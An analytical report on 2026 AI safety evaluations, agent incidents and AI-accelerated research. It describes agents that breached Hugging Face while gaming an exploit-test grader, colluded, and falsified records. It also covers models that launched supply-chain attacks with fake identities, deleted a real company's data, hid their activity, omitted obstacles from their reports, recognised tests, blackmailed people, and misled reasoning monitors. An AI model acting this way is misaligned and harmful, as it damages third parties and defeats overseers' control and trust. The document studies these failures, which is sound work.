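AISI then designed a test around *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach the people who rely on it. Models had recently attempted such attacks on real open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. AISI gave models difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything outside the exercise, so no real project was at risk.

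GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive simulated developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the filters that are supposed to block such activity in the public version.

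Clearer instructions made a large difference. OpenAI published separate figures from AISI's test, in which Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. When AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. AISI later reported a rate of 29.2 per cent, so neither that figure nor the 12 per cent should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

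Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. The only reply it received was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the message was probably automated. An employee who did this would be looking for an excuse, but Astra may also have done it because its training rewarded finishing the task.

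The two models rank in the opposite order on other tests. OpenAI gave each model a nearly impossible hacking exercise and placed an easier target outside the assignment, in the surrounding test system, to see whether the model would attack it. Sol mounted a substantial attack on this forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, asked the models to label data for a study of AI welfare, and Astra falsified labels far less often than Sol.

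| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked a forbidden target in a hacking exercise (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or barrier at work (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in office tasks (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data labels (Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% |

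Astra looks like the more dangerous model in the first row and the less dangerous one in the others. This may be partly because AISI's figure counts completed attacks. A more capable model will complete more of the attacks it begins, so the figure partly measures skill. OpenAI's training also penalised cheating on other tasks, and the effect may have carried over to some situations better than to others.

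GPT-6.2 Astra scored similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to the system card quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The newer model was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. thezvi argues that similar scores are a step backwards when models are becoming more capable. This is reasonable if the harm a model can do grows faster than its misbehaviour declines.

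### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI itself, compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Some researchers believed that a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences in sign language. When Herbert Terrace, who led the project, studied the recordings, he concluded that Nim was largely imitating and responding to his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying AI scheming likewise attribute human traits to the system, rely too much on striking anecdotes and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for.

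The blackmail experiment shows why this criticism is persuasive. The affair and the planned replacement appear close together in a short set of emails, much as a thriller writer would arrange them. Language models are trained on many thrillers, so the model may simply have continued the story as such stories usually go. Saying that it "wanted to survive" adds an explanation the experiment did not test. Summerfield and colleagues ask for proper control conditions and more care with words such as "wants" and "schemes".

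Researchers who run such tests can reply that they are looking for failures and don't claim to measure how common they are. Car crash tests are useful even though the wall is put there on purpose and few drivers will ever hit one like it. Similarly, a model that commits blackmail because it is continuing a story has still sent the threat. If it had access to a real email account, it could harm the victim whether or not it had a survival instinct.

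This reply successfully defends the claim that a model can behave badly under some conditions, but it doesn't support any estimate of how often a model will do so at work. Researchers need tests that resemble ordinary use to estimate that. OpenAI reran 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents, with Astra completing the last step of each. A monitoring system flagged 34 cases, or 0.063 per cent, as misbehaviour to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as using a password without permission. It flagged 73 cases for Sol. No case from either model appeared to be part of a broader plan against its users.

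At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, enough to need monitoring. Nearly all the flagged cases that OpenAI describes involve a model pushing too hard to finish its work. Most were closer to the cheating AISI found in its hacking tests, and were nothing like the plots in the staged experiments. AISI defines cheating as breaking a rule or leaving the permitted area to achieve the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried this at least some of the time.

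The dispute has narrowed since 2025, because AISI could base its supply-chain test on real events. It is still fair to ask whether any new experiment has a control condition and whether it gives the model a reasonable alternative to misbehaving.

### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. Researchers usually look for it in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. During one experimental training run that Apollo and OpenAI studied, the rate of such awareness in this reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Newer models show it more often. Apollo found it in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, reports still more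 signs of it.

These figures cover only what a model writes down. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that Astra writes down less than its predecessors, so the true rate may be higher. If later models write down even less, researchers will find it harder to tell when a model has recognised a test.

Some evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it stated that it was in a test.

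Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of the situations that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, researchers will see it misbehave in

(1 − *a*) × *m*

of them. A model that would misbehave 20 per cent of the time, and recognises half its tests, will misbehave in 10 per cent of them. The researchers would get the rate wrong but would still find the problem. They would miss it entirely only if the model recognised nearly every test in which it would otherwise misbehave. Unfortunately this is possible, since the situations that offer the most temptation are often the ones that look most staged.

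Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness and the three days available for testing, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" that Astra is aligned or that it is misaligned. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case against OpenAI's hacking exercise. The post cannot rule out that Astra is only pretending to be aligned, though nothing in the exercise shows that it is.

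OpenAI tried to correct for test awareness when it reran staff tasks. When it excluded every case in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement, though the correction can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

Another approach is to make the tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues built simulations that none of their four models could reliably distinguish from real use. But in April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment to see what it could learn there. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

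A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make an alarming result less alarming. Astra often considered that AISI's supply-chain test might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. OpenAI accepts that if Astra attacked only because it knew the developers and their software were imaginary, the test would be notably weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world.

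This excuse would be reassuring only if models were right about what is real. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then exceeded their permissions. In AISI's own hacking tests in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

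## Measurements of how far AI already builds its successors

Apollo had only three days to examine GPT-6 Astra. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if AI helps a developer finish each model sooner, there is less time to check that model before it starts work on the next. A hidden flaw could also spread, since a model that writes training code or chooses training data can influence the next one. The Straits Times reports that AISI told the government that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve later ones, according to Business Standard.

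Public tests provide little evidence of how far AI already builds its successors. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the test's ceiling fifteen months later. But reproducing a paper is only a first step towards writing one, and Anthropic accepts that such tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. That evidence has to come from inside the companies, which decide what to release.

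### How much of the work Claude leads

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. This is AL4 on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at that level or above, and none was at AL5. The figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, for which the company used its own models to rate internal records such as Slack messages.

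"Leads" overstates Claude's role, because a person still gives the instruction and supervises the result. At AL5, Claude would also have to find the problem, decide what to do about it and put the solution into use. The index also does not measure how important the work was. The 26 per cent could include many routine experiments and few of the decisions that make a new model better.

Anthropic admits that the industry has no standard way to make these measurements and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the same model rated both months in the same way, its biases would distort the rise between them less than either month's figure, so the rise is more convincing than the exact percentage.

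Anthropic's figures on its own agents bear more directly on whether people can still inspect the work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked actions before the agents took them and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person. This arrangement is sensible because nobody could read everything that 30,000 agents do, but it means that people mostly see what the automated systems select.

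### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurement, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people also had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks that month as flat. OpenAI aims next to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

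*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports a more independent test. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the questions behind two unpublished research papers. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. This suggests that a model can be a capable engineer and still lack the judgement to produce research that experts accept. The developers' figures mostly don't separate these two abilities. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, however, and people's papers get rejected too.

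### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

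Part of this estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how steeply the score rose before and after October 2025, including models that Anthropic had not released, and found that the later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier figure, from the safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR attributes the difference to the newer unreleased models. People outside the company saw a slower trend because they couldn't see its best models.

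METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would now be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI raises that to twice the old pace.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, some of the doubling would not reflect faster progress across the frontier as a whole.

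The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different method. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord argues that after allowing for that jump, the remaining slope is only 1.4 times the old one. Rodriguez reports a reply from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says that the test scores are the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, but not the main evidence METR relied on.

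This may be true, but it's an awkward defence because outsiders can't examine the stronger evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can still do some checking, as the economist Karthik Tadepalli did when he used public data to compare Anthropic with other companies. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

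### Why staff report much larger gains

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

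People can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers thought the tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use them. The trial gives good reason not to rely only on Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, though it is poor evidence of their actual speed in 2026, because the tools it tested were far weaker than today's.

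Surveys can also reassure people more than they should. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion for other reasons, but found that the survey provided little support for it because the sample was too small, the questions were too crude, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

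Even if the employees were right about their own work, the company would not necessarily move 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole process then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the overall speedup would be only 2.2 times, because people would still have to do the rest. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own opinion on LessWrong, similarly argues that if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding has a limited effect even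 on the amount of code produced.

A company could remove this bottleneck by letting AI review the code as well. That would speed up development but remove one of the points where a person checks the work.

### The threshold that Anthropic set itself

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for this kind of acceleration. The company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects two years of progress, at the old rate, in a single year. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost would also cross the threshold.

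Anthropic's view changed quickly in 2026. In August, its *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

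When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. thezvi reports that Anthropic's estimate at the time was at least 1.5. On 10 November, the company told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says that the model does not meet the threshold, but calls this assessment uncertain.

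These statements are compatible, since the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. Using forecasts also makes sense when measurements arrive late. Anthropic told investors that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. However, outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a measurement, and Anthropic has not published how much acceleration it expects, from which models, or when.

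### When the loop would sustain itself

A simple model shows when recursive self-improvement would keep itself going and when it would fade.

Suppose each doubling of research effort yields *r* doublings of AI capability. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so each doubling of capability doubles the effort available for the next round. An initial doubling of effort then yields *r* doublings of capability in the first round, *r* × *r* in the second, and *r* × *r* × *r* in the third.

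| Round | Gain in capability if *r* = 0.7 | Gain in capability if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 doublings (1.6 times) | 1.20 doublings (2.3 times) |
| Second | 0.49 doublings (1.4 times) | 1.44 doublings (2.7 times) |
| Third | 0.34 doublings (1.3 times) | 1.73 doublings (3.3 times) |
| All three | 1.53 doublings (2.9 times) | 4.37 doublings (21 times) |

When *r* is 0.7, each round adds less than the one before, and even endless rounds would make the AI only about five times as capable. At exactly 1, every round adds the same amount. When *r* is 1.2, each round adds more, and the gains have no limit within the model. If *r* is low, the loop would not keep itself going, but people could still make progress by adding researchers and computers.

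The model doesn't specify how long a round takes, and *r* may fall as the easier discoveries run out, as Thorstad argues. Better AI also won't double the research effort if people, experiments or the supply of chips hold it back. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident in that finding.

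Anthropic's doubled pace is consistent with *r* being either above or below 1. If good coding agents made research twice as fast in October 2025 and nothing else changed, test scores would rise faster from then on, but at a steady rate. In a self-sustaining loop, the rate would keep increasing. METR thinks the acceleration may itself be increasing, but a steeper straight line is hard to distinguish from a gentle curve with only a year of scores.

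### Whether self-improvement has begun

People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun are often using different definitions. Amodei describes it as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and by that definition it has begun. The Indian Express reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor without human intervention. By that definition it has not begun, judging by METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life", early indications that this could change soon.

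Estimates of how soon AI will reach full self-improvement are mostly guesswork. thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away, but says the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's figures to near-complete automation by the end of 2027. This assumes that the rest of the work will be no harder to hand over to AI than the first quarter of it was. Sceptics have also forecast poorly. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and now says he was seriously wrong.

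### What an independent measurement would need

A developer's own figures can show that it uses AI heavily and increasingly. They are much weaker evidence of how much this speeds up its research, because measuring that requires a comparison with the same company working without AI. METR had to estimate that comparison from Anthropic's past, which may be a poor guide. Progress between 2023 and 2025 could have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is.

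An experiment would be better. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams that may use its newest model or teams that must use an older one, then ask outside researchers to judge the results without knowing which team produced them. The projects would have to include messy work with no obvious right answer, since METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The experiment would be expensive, and a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to deny half its teams the best model. It would also measure only the help that one model gives, so it could miss gains that build up over several generations of models.

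It would be easier for developers to regularly publish a common measure. In November, OpenAI published how the *perplexity* of its models had improved over time and invited other developers to do the same, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If all companies used the same text, outsiders could better compare their pace, though they could not tell from perplexity how much of the improvement was due to AI. Any such measure will also need updating. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

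## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. Within weeks, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that agents in their own tests had also acted against real organisations. All these agents were being tested, but they attacked real people and computers, so critics cannot object that nobody was at risk, as they can with staged experiments.

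### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In this test, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data, the *flag*. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. It had turned off the filters that block hacking in its public products. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

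Many of the tasks were probably impossible, though the test's designers had not intended this. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a message asking for help on a server that agents used to install software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry with the research group Redwood Research, found that more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

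The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting the intended weakness. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they obtained them. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

One agent organised much of this effort and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Other agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chances, so that the rest could learn how the grading worked. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used weaknesses in the company's software to get into its servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

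METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers. It had an AI system sort the reasons that 100 agents wrote down as they joined. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the grader or access to it, and 89 cited solutions or records of other attempts. Most gave both reasons, and METR did not have time to check the sorting in detail. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers, but both accounts hold that the agents were trying to pass the test.

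The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One judged it malicious and refused to join, while another carried on, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". METR searched about 1,300 records of agents' work and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials and some private data. They also broke into a customer's system on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its data was affected. OpenAI first found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved.

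Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and a team at the company noticed around the end of that month. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity then knocked the software server offline on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed hacking tests three days later.

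Agents also attacked OpenAI itself, gaining administrator control of part of its research computing on 19 July. The company later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. METR's inquiry did not cover this attack, so the only public account comes from OpenAI.

### Four breaches at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems in three incidents. Anthropic (2026) later added a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

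Claude Opus 4.7 did the clearest damage. While looking for a fictional company, it found a real one with a similar name, downloaded its user data in bulk and deleted its records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public library that programmers use to install most Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

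An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that it was on the real internet. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. An easy way to abandon the task might have prevented the attack.

### AISI's tests with live internet access

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI compared two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them, in 122 runs. To test what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, AISI deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

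In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent persistently using potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

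AISI found no resulting harm. It stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. AISI also acknowledges that in several cases the agent would have succeeded if a person had not been vigilant.

### Error, over-eagerness or opposition

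These incidents have three plausible explanations: people set up the tests badly, the agents went too far in pursuing their tasks, or the agents were working against their developers. More than one can apply to the same incident.

| Incident | Human error | Over-eager pursuit of the task | Opposition to the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Impossible tasks, weak barriers, missed warnings | Strong evidence | They deceived graders, but to pass the test |
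| Mythos 5's malicious software | Internet left on by mistake | Strong evidence | None found |
| Opus 4.7's attack on a company | Internet left on by mistake | Strong evidence: it did not check that it had permission | None found |
| Anthropic's research model | Internet left on by mistake | Some evidence, though it eventually stopped | None found |
| AISI's agents | Few limits stated, some tasks described wrongly | Strong evidence | One hid its activity, but to complete the task |

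Human error made every one of these incidents possible or easier. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told its agents what they must not do on the internet. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly sealed. But these errors explain only how the agents were able to take unauthorised actions, not why they took them.

Anthropic initially put too much of the blame on human error. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown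 the same computer outputs without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and also faults the model for recklessness. The research model looks better because it stopped, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

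AISI's evidence supports the same conclusion. AISI had worded some tasks in a way that led the agent to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs, the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to succeed within them. On 23 October, AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the open-source project. Its title, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, attributes the fault partly to the model.

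OpenAI's training records give the best evidence of where over-eagerness comes from. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and the training rewarded it for a correct answer. OpenAI found that such cheating increased during the training that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, as did probing of forbidden infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents. During the ExploitGym runs, agents were more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work.

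Investigators could show opposition only by finding an agent that worked against its developers for some purpose beyond its task, and nobody has published such a finding. METR identified at least 96 agents that had falsified parts of their own records. This is alarming, but these were small trials, and their stated purpose was to fool an automated grader. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

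The agents' behaviour only partly matches the theory of instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR sorted, 66 showed an interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, much as Bostrom would expect of a system pursuing almost any goal. But the agents did not consistently protect themselves. Several gave up their own runs to help the others, and one reasoned, "We should obey collective." The agents were accepting orders from one another that no person had given, which is a control problem even though it isn't a plot against OpenAI. OpenAI suggests they learned this from training that rewarded teamwork.

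The evidence against opposition is weaker because it relies heavily on the reasoning the agents wrote down. Anthropic admits that it should not have used that reasoning alone to make strong claims about what Claude believed. Investigators found no hostile purpose, but they cannot rule one out.

OpenAI's incident of 20 September, in which an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet, is harder to classify. Bypassing safeguards goes further than using access that was left open, but both an over-eager agent and a hostile one would do it. The November cyberattack on Britain's benefits ministry should be classed as misuse unless investigators find that no person directed it.

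### Whether the incidents deserve alarm

According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, since breaking into a well-defended company would show that a model is powerful. The suspicion is understandable but fits the facts poorly. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents. AISI has no model to sell, and OpenAI's report describes several warnings that its own staff failed to act on.

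A better sceptical argument is that the agents did roughly what the tests encouraged. Researchers had told them to hack, removed the usual safeguards and sometimes given them impossible problems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to attack forbidden infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software used in its public products. On this view, the incidents are a reason to run better tests, and ordinary customers have little to worry about.

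Most of this is probably right, and it rules out the more lurid interpretations. But a model can do harm without hostile intent. Opus 4.7 had mistaken the company whose records it deleted for part of an exercise, but that didn't reduce the damage. Developers also run their most capable models internally before release, often without the safeguards that protect customers, and a hundredfold reduction in public products doesn't make those internal agents safer.

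An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. A reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. These views are compatible, because even if the reader is right about why the agents did it, the investigator is worried about what more capable agents might do for the same reason.

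Newer models may take harmful actions less often. Anthropic simulated the kind of exercise in which Mythos 5 had gone wrong, with no solution inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of Mythos 5's earlier statements that a situation was simulated were wrong.

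Written reasoning can mislead a monitor as well. Anthropic found that a new system for reviewing its models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled the system. Another new system, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

### Why a handful of cases cannot give a rate

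Estimating how often agents do such things requires knowing how many had the opportunity, and AISI's figures come closest to showing this. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. But most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Because the runs were not independent, Mythos 5's true rate under the same conditions could be well above or below 21 per cent.

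Anthropic's figures suggest a much lower rate. It examined about 141,000 runs in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet during a hacking test. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, were involved in its first three incidents. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic was looking for serious breaches while AISI counted a wider range of actions, and the models and tasks were different. A hospital or a bank cannot use either figure to predict how its own agents will behave.

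Outsiders also learn only about incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Anthropic did not notice its January breach until August, when it was gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is commendable, but a developer that searches thoroughly will look more dangerous than one that doesn't search at all, which gives developers a reason not to search. The published incidents could make agents look safer than they are, because some incidents are missed or not disclosed, or more dangerous, because dramatic cases are more likely to attract attention than dull ones.

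Most of the accounts come from the organisations whose precautions failed, including AISI, which said it would ask METR for an independent review. OpenAI let three investigators work on its premises for six days, but it chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions in drafting the report.

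The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. The investigators also could not question the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

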